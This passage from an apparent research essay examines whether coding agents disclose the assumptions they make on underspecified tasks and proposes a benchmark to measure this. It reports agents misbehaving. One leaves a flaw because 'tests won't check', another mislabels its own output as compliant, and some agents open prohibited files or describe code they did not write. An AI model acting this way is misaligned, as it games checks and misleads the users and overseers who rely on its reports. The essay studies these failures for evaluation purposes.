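This timing fits the idea that choices get lost over a long run, but it doesn't show that agents report early choices less often than late ones. In CtxGap, agents could answer nearly any question about their own runs, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea. Agents are more likely to lose earlier choices when work continues in a new session. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, an agent working on the tenth request had no memory of the third, so it could recover an earlier assumption only from the code.

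If this explanation is right, a log kept during coding should help more than a request at the end. A list made before coding would miss later choices, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents, describes the same limit for planning with the user in advance. Users liked clarifying questions during a run, but according to the paper, a question about every decision would probably overburden them. Its display of the agent's work listed the assumptions instead. A coding agent could similarly log each choice and interrupt the user only for those that are hard to reverse.

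### Too little room, or a stronger instruction

Some assumptions go unsaid because the agent never writes a message where it could state them. This limited disclosure in the experiment on conflicts between memories and skill files. The plugin that Fang and colleagues built showed that format also affects how much a user learns about the choices an agent does mention.

But format doesn't explain every unstated assumption. Many answers in *Ambig-DS* named the chosen column, so they had room for a clause about the other one. A required section for assumptions might still have prompted agents to add that clause, which a longer word limit alone wouldn't do.

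The evidence that other instructions can take priority is mostly about asking questions. For example, agents asked fewer questions when Stoisser and colleagues warned them against unnecessary ones. A similar warning could suppress flags. But agents hardly ever flagged gaps even without that warning, so it can't explain all of the missing flags, although the harness's own instructions may have contributed.

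An agent may leave assumptions unsaid because it has no place to put them or because a rule to be concise outweighs disclosure. These explanations are easy to confuse, since such a rule also leaves less room. A developer can test which applies by keeping the rule and adding a compulsory "Assumptions" heading. If the agent then flags its choices, it mainly lacked a place for them. If it writes "none" but flags its choices once the rule is removed, the rule was outweighing disclosure. If it flags nothing in either case, the developer should suspect that it never identified the choices, and try a test or an independent review.

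### Training that rewards a finished answer

During reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer and gradually learns to produce answers that score well. If the score depends on passing tests, admitting doubt about a choice does not raise it. If people or other models also grade the answer, the admission might even lower the score. OpenAI reports that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

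Two runs in Wang and colleagues' study look like the result of such training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left a flaw in its code because "tests won't check", and Qwen3.8 left a feature switched off by default after reasoning that only part of it was required. Both patches passed the evaluation. But two examples can't show how developers trained these models. Changing a model's training and checking whether it discloses more would give better evidence. Three projects have done something close to that, two with questions and one with admissions.

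In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask questions by showing it examples. They suspected that models write code straight away because ordinary training data presents every instruction as complete. They had Google's Gemini rewrite programming problems to make each one ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, then write questions whose answers would fix the flaw. They used the resulting 29,896 examples to train DeepSeek Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters.

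On a benchmark of deliberately flawed problems, training raised the model's rate of asking questions from 24.1 to 57.4 percent, and a variant of the training raised it to 63.6 percent. Missing information was easier for the model to spot than contradictions. With the variant, it asked questions on about 76 percent of the incomplete problems but only 49 percent of the inconsistent ones. The benchmark somewhat favoured asking, because Wu and colleagues had reworded problems that weren't flawed enough to prompt a question.

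The model's coding ability held up only on complete problems, although the abstract describes it as maintained. On flawed problems, the share of programs that passed all their tests fell from 42.0 to 35.3 percent, even though the model asked more questions than before and received correct answers. The share fell to 29.4 percent in the variant that asked the most questions. One possible reason is that the training examples ended with the question, so the model never practised using the answer. These results are from a small model in April 2025, and current agents may behave quite differently.

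A year later, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used rewards to teach a model which questions were worth asking. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, doesn't write code. It reads an incomplete bug report, questions a simulated user and passes the answers to a separate coding agent. They first trained it on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports. Each set of questions received a score from 0 to 1 on four measures:

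- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that aren't generic or near-duplicates.
- **Answerability:** the share that the user could answer from the complete report.
- **Relevance:** how strongly the kind of information requested was associated with success in an earlier experiment.

The reward was the average of the four:

reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4

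A set of questions that fell below the threshold on one measure received no reward, so the model couldn't earn points by asking for information already in the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't reward success on the coding task directly, because every training step would have required full runs of the coding agent.

They tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete bug reports, with the same coding agent throughout:

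| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after training on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the rewards. Without the reward for answerability, success fell back to 24.4 percent. CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with fewer questions, which is impressive for a small model. But every report in the test was incomplete, so the experiment doesn't measure how often CLARITI would bother a user whose report was already clear. The rewards taught it to ask better questions about the gaps it could detect, but it still struggled when detecting a gap required a deep understanding of the code. GPT-5 was better at this.

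Neither project trained a model to flag a choice it had already made. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) comes closer, because it trains a model to report on its own work. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, a system message prompted it to write a second output, called a confession. The confession had to list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer had followed them, and list any "uncertainties, ambiguities" or difficult judgement calls.

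A separate reward model scored the model's confession only for honesty, including how well it covered the uncertainties. That score didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model wasn't penalised for admitting a fault. In one example, the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those counts even though they were wrong, then admitted in the confession that it hadn't complied. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

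The confession format covers assumptions, at least those the model recognises as ambiguities or judgement calls, but the published results only measure whether the model admits to breaking instructions. Suppose an agent returns an empty list where the user wanted an error. If the request didn't mention that case, the agent has broken no instruction, so its silence wouldn't count as a failure to confess. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models. A confession would alert the user to an assumption only if the harness displayed it.

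OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning, which is another reason not to treat silence in a reasoning trace as proof that a model has nothing to report. All three projects show that training can change how often models ask or admit things, but not that earlier training caused the silence, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. When confessions failed, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty does little in such cases, which include unnoticed assumptions.

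## What test would show whether the instruction is followed?

A good test has to measure whether the agent notices a choice and whether it reports that choice. It also has to show that the instruction causes any extra reports, that these reports describe what the code does, and that a user could act on them. Researchers could build most of this test from existing benchmarks made for other purposes.

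### Pairs of tasks and four prompts

The test needs pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, like those in *Ambig-DS*. A suitable pair could use UT Austin's search tool. In the clear version, the user says that an empty query should print nothing and return 0. In the underspecified version, the user writes "Make them print no results and return 0", which could mean printing nothing or printing the words "no results". The repository, model and harness stay the same.

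Each version then runs with four prompts:

| Prompt | What it adds to the request | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Nothing | How often the agent flags assumptions anyway |
| One line | "State any assumptions you made in your final report" | The effect of the usual instruction |
| Structured | A list with what the request left open, what the code does and one alternative, or "none" | Whether a fixed format helps |
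| Unrelated | An instruction of the same length that asks for something else in the report, such as the files changed | Whether any extra instruction would have the same effect |

The test needs an unrelated instruction for comparison because almost any request for more detail makes a report longer, and a longer report has more room for assumptions. If a request for the changed files produced as many flagged assumptions as a request for assumptions, the wording would hardly matter. The structured instruction is longer than the one-line version, so it should be compared with a longer unrelated instruction.

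Some agents will ask a question instead of making an assumption. In *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), a simulated user answers questions about the missing information and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. A test of whether agents state their assumptions could have the simulated user tell the agent to use its best judgment whenever it asks a question, so that it still has to make an assumption. Researchers should count the questions separately, because an agent that asks about a gap has already told the user about it.

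With 40 pairs, four prompts and three runs of each, the test takes 960 runs for one model in one harness. It should cover several harnesses. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on underspecified tasks by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

AM-Bench also shows how hard it is to change only one detail of a request. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting. The full request prohibits access to protected profiles, and the tool that opens them is described as unnecessary. Another version omits the prohibition but also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which invites it to open the profiles. Some of the 73-point fall in compliance that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore come from the new wording rather than the missing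 rule.

### Finding the gaps that matter

*LHAW*, which Scale AI developed, offers a way to choose which details to remove. A language model splits a complete request into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores from 0 to 1. Criticality is high if a wrong value would make the task fail, and guessability is high if the agent could recover the value from somewhere else. The method ranks the pieces by a single number:

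priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output file name that only the user knows scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

These scores are only predictions, so Scale AI then removes one or two pieces, runs agents several times on the new request, and sorts that request by the results. Two runs count as ending in the same state if they pass and fail the same checks.

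| Class | What happens in repeated runs | What a user needs from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | A question or a flag |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the end states differ | A flag, since the choice varies from run to run |
| Benign | Every run succeeds and ends in the same state | Usually nothing |

Which class a gap belongs to depends on the model. On 31 SWE-bench Pro variants that Scale AI classed as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded in three runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once on 45 percent of them. Three runs are also too few to classify a gap reliably, because an agent that guesses a detail correctly one time in five will still fail three times in a row in 51 percent of cases (0.8³). Researchers should therefore classify the gaps separately for each model they test, use more than three runs, and exclude those runs from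 the final scores.

Scale AI discards a fourth class of variants, called "new task". If someone removes the ages from a request to find all users between 18 and 34, the result is a complete request for all users. Agents that return all users fail the original checks, even though they have fully answered the request they were given. *LHAW* excludes a variant as a new task when every run reaches the same answer and a language model judges that the answer satisfies the request as written.

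That filter could remove some of the assumptions that agents are least likely to notice. Agents also reach the same answer when they all follow the same convention, as with the six rate limiters. A better filter would discard a variant only if the shortened request leaves no workable alternative, which is the third condition in Wu's definition.

Results also depend on how a detail is removed. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6 percent of the variants in which Scale AI deleted a detail, but on only 19.2 percent of those in which Scale AI replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Scale AI suggests that vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may let them notice that something is missing. A test that only deleted details would probably overstate how well agents notice missing information.

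People should also read every variant. In one spreadsheet task, the pipeline deleted the words "horizontally centered" and left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". Every spreadsheet already satisfies that instruction, so the agent has no sensible assumption to flag.

### Reading assumptions off the code

Ji and colleagues conclude that underspecification mainly makes agents guess rather than fail. Failed tests therefore reveal only the guesses that went wrong. To find the others, researchers also have to check for assumptions in code that passes.

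The researchers can test a gap they created by writing a probe, which is an input for which the possible readings lead to different behavior. For the search tool, the probe is an empty query, and the researchers record whether the program prints the words, prints nothing or does something else. The result shows which assumption the code is based on, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

Probes can be wrong too. For SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues checked the acceptance tests for each of their 100 projects against three programs: a reference solution, another that behaved the same way, and one written to break a requirement. The tests accepted the first two and rejected the third. A probe should give the same result for two differently written programs based on the same reading, and a different result for a program based on the other reading.

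Agents also make assumptions that nobody planned. All 180 programs in Wu's benchmark contained at least two, even those for standard exercises. The clear version of a task will contain some as well. If the agent lists an assumption that isn't in the researchers' key, a person has to check it against Wu's three conditions. People should also review a sample of the programs without seeing the agent's list, to find assumptions that both the agent and the researchers overlooked.

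### Five measures

No single score can capture whether the flags are complete, correct and useful.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Recall | Material assumptions the agent flagged ÷ all material assumptions in the code |
| Agreement | Flags that describe the code correctly ÷ flags about a material assumption |
| Precision | Entries that correctly describe a real assumption ÷ all entries in the list |
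| False flags on clear tasks | Entries about something the request settled or the code doesn't do, per clear task |
| Usability | Flags that lead a reader to the right decision ÷ flags about a material assumption |

Agreement between an agent's stated assumptions and its code needs its own measure, because an agent can describe one behaviour and program another. Li and colleagues asked agents about 512 client requirements and separately tested whether the software met each one. In 6.1 to 7.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, the agent explained the requirement correctly but delivered code that failed its tests. A user who reads "the tool prints nothing for an empty query" might not check that this is true.

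On a clear task, an entry counts as a false flag only if the user had already settled the point or the entry misdescribes the code. "I assumed that an empty query should print nothing" is a false flag if the user said so in the request. "I treated a query made up of spaces as empty" isn't, because neither version of the request mentions spaces. Otherwise, the test would penalise agents for noticing real gaps that the researchers forgot to close.

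To measure usability, researchers could show the final report, without the code, to someone who knows what the imaginary user wanted. That person decides whether to accept the result and, if not, writes a correction. Another agent applies the correction, and the probe shows whether the behaviour is now right. A vague flag would fail this test, and so would a clear one that came after the agent had deleted a database. Xu and colleagues had people check questions and grade answers in the CtxGap study, but they didn't study end users, so this part of the test would be new.

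Researchers should also record how often the code works. If an instruction to flag assumptions made agents write worse programs, many users wouldn't want it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts a set of 40 underspecified tasks in two runs, one without the one-line instruction and one with it. In each run, its programs contain 120 material assumptions in total.

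| | No instruction | One-line instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Material assumptions | 120 | 120 |
| Noticed | 60 | 80 |
| Flagged | 12 | 54 |

Recall is the product of two shares. The first is how many of the assumptions the agent noticed, and the second is how many of those it reported:

recall = (noticed ÷ all) × (flagged ÷ noticed)

Without the instruction, that gives 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. With it, recall is 0.667 × 0.675 = 0.45.

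Most of the improvement comes from the agent reporting more of the assumptions it notices. If the instruction had only helped it notice more, and it had still reported a fifth of them, it would have flagged 16. If the instruction had only improved reporting, the agent would have flagged about 40 of the 60 it noticed. With both changes, the total is 54.

Separating the assumptions the agent noticed from those it missed also helps in choosing what to try next. With the instruction, the agent still left 66 assumptions unflagged, and it never noticed 40 of them. Even if it reported everything it noticed, recall would rise only from 0.45 to 0.667. An independent review of the code could therefore do more than a more forceful instruction, which someone who saw only the overall recall might try.

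Of the 54 flags, 48 match the code (an agreement of 0.89), so the user gets a correct account of 40 percent of the material assumptions. The other six flags point the user to the right choice but misstate what the program does.

Precision depends on what else is in the lists. Suppose that, besides the 54 flags above, they contain 66 entries describing real assumptions that wouldn't matter to the user and 40 false entries, for a total of 160. Precision is then (48 + 66) ÷ 160, or 0.71, but only 48 entries, or 30 percent, are both correct and matter to the user. Most users could cope with that if each report had four entries, but probably not if it had 40.

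### Estimating what the agent noticed

The number of assumptions an agent noticed is the hardest figure to obtain. Researchers can search the trace for any mention of an alternative, but this undercounts them because vendors often hide part of the reasoning. The instruction could also distort the comparison, because an agent that expects to list its assumptions may write down alternatives it would otherwise have considered but not mentioned.

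SWE-Clar suggests a second method. It splits each run into two copies after the agent finishes questioning the client. One copy is asked about the requirements and the other writes the code, so the copy writing the code never sees questions that might reveal a missing requirement.

A test of flagging could split the run later, after the agent has finished coding but before it writes its report. One copy would write the report as usual. The other would answer an open question, such as "Which choices did the request leave open, and what did you choose?" This would probably overestimate what the agent had already noticed, since the question may lead it to look for new gaps. Mentioning the empty query in the question would raise the estimate further. If the trace and the answers to the open question both indicate that the instruction mainly improved reporting, researchers can be fairly confident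 of that without an exact number.

### Repeats, judges and boilerplate

An agent that flags an assumption once may not flag it the next time. Huang and colleagues ran each AM-Bench task three times in every condition and reported how often an agent succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded all three times. On underspecified tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash was more likely to succeed at least once (39.9 percent, compared with 36.1 percent for GLM-5.3), but GLM-5.3 was more likely to succeed all three times (12.3 percent, compared with 11.0 percent).

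A team relies on a standing instruction in every session, so it matters whether an agent flags an assumption in every run or only in some. If an agent had a 45 percent chance of flagging a particular assumption in each run, and the runs were independent, it would flag it at least once in three runs 83 percent of the time, but in all three only 9 percent of the time. Real agents probably flag some assumptions nearly always and others almost never, which is another reason to report both figures.

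Three runs of one task also provide less information than single runs of three different tasks, so researchers should resample whole tasks when they calculate the margin of error, as Li and colleagues did. On 100 projects, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 67 percent had a 95 percent confidence interval from 58 to 76. Forty pairs should be enough to detect a rise in recall from 0.10 to 0.45, but probably not a difference of a few points between the one-line and structured instructions.

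With hundreds of reports to score, researchers will want to use a language model to match the entries to the known assumptions. They need to compare the model's labels with people's, because the model may give credit to a neat list with alternatives even when its contents are wrong. For this comparison, two people should independently label a random sample of reports from each of the four prompts, without knowing which prompt produced each report.

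Agreement between two automated methods isn't a substitute for comparison with human judgment. *ClarEval* reports that its scoring rules, which look for keywords in the agent's questions, agreed with GPT-4o on 96.5 percent of 200 exchanges. GPT-4o had also rewritten the benchmark's tasks to make them ambiguous. Three software engineers reviewed the tasks, but the 96.5 percent doesn't measure agreement with people.

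A judge's high overall accuracy can also hide errors that distort the comparison. Suppose the judge in the invented example recognises every real flag but also wrongly counts 5 percent of the unflagged assumptions as flagged. Without the instruction, the measured recall would be 0.145, which is 45 percent above the true 0.10. With the instruction, it would be 0.48, close to the true 0.45. Researchers should therefore publish the judge's error rates separately for flagged and unflagged assumptions, and for each prompt.

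Some entries match a task only because they would match almost any task. "I assumed that the inputs are valid" is true of most programs. To detect these entries, researchers can score the list from one task against the assumptions of another task of the same kind. If the agent's 54 flags fell to 18 when the lists were shuffled like this, up to a third of its apparent success could be boilerplate. Simply subtracting the 18 would be wrong, because a generic entry can still be true and useful. But if shuffled lists score nearly as well as the real ones, the matching rule is too lenient. AssumptionMiner's rule would probably fail this check, since it requires little more than the right category.

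### What a long list costs the user

An agent could achieve perfect recall by listing every choice it made. In an article published by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, the writer argues that a list of 40 open questions helps about as much as a feature description with 40 hidden assumptions. The writer presents no data, but suggests prioritizing gaps where the answer could change the scope of the work, who is allowed to do what, or what the data or outcome means. The empty search would qualify, but the choice of a hash map usually wouldn't.

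The article also recommends having the assistant sort its material into confirmed, assumed and unknown items, and quote a source for everything it calls confirmed. The structured prompt could require quotes too. If the agent had to quote the words in the request that settled the output format, it would be harder for it to present its own guess as the user's decision, and a program could check that the request contains those words.

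Scale AI measured a similar downside to asking questions. It varied what it told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was, then counted the agent's questions over 300 runs and measured the average gain in the share of checks it passed.

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions | Gain in checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
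| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

When the user was waiting, the agent asked 80 more questions than by default but gained only 2.3 points. When the user was very busy, it asked 62 fewer and lost 6.6 points. The default was therefore close to a sensible compromise on these tasks. Flags may follow the same pattern, with the first few providing most of the benefit, though a reader can skip a flag more easily than a question that stops the work.

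A simple calculation favours flagging. A flag is worth reading if

chance that the user wants a change × time saved by catching it now > time to read it

If a flag takes 20 seconds to read and could save ten minutes, it is worth reading when the user has at least a one in 30 chance of wanting a change. Many assumptions would pass that test individually, but if the list is so long that the user stops reading, the important flags are missed too.

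Researchers could test how list length affects readers by placing the same important flag at random positions in lists of 3, 10 and 30 entries, then recording how often people notice it and how long they take. They could also calculate recall using only the first three entries in each report. An agent that put the riskiest assumptions first would do well on that measure even if its full list was long.

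### What the existing benchmarks could supply

*ClarEval* could supply many of the tasks. It contains 750 programming problems, each in three versions. One version leaves out the goal, one leaves out constraints, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. It also records the missing information. One of its scores is the share of missing constraints that an agent asks about in its first reply. Counting flags instead of questions would make this score a measure of recall.

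The benchmark currently counts a stated assumption, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", as an error because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking about it. Researchers would have to change that scoring and replace the benchmark's single prompt, which tells every agent to ask, with the four described above. Some of the tasks are also too vague for stating an assumption to be a sensible response. In one, the user has a list of integers and wants a function to "process them". An agent could state its guess, but the guess would almost certainly be wrong. GPT-4o passed the tests on 8.9 percent of the ambiguous tasks and 89.0 percent of the clarified ones.

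AM-Bench could cover actions that a probe of finished code would miss, such as opening a private file. It logs those actions and checks them against constraints that the user may not have stated. But Huang and colleagues count only explicit requests for information or permission as clarification, so an agent that opened the file and reported "I assumed I was allowed to open it" would score the same as one that opened it and said nothing.

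Flags could be especially informative on these tasks because agents rarely asked about constraints. No run succeeded when a task omitted them. Huang and colleagues estimate that success would have risen to only 3.2 percent if every agent that asked for clarification had then done as well as it did with the full request. A flag in the final report would come too late to prevent a violation, but it would still alert the user to a possible one.

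SWE-Clar has the most realistic gaps in its client requests. Li and colleagues tested two models without letting them question the client. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, delivered software that passed every acceptance test on 6 of the 100 projects, compared with 49 when it could ask questions and 75 when it had the complete requirements from the start. So the original requests leave out a lot that matters. But the benchmark scores only the software and the agent's answers to direct questions, not what the agent tells the client on delivery.

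The condition without client contact would be a good one for testing the four prompts, because the agent would have to make many material assumptions and the existing acceptance tests could identify many of the wrong ones. Researchers would need to add the clear versions, write probes for assumptions that happened to be right, and score the message the agent delivers with the software.
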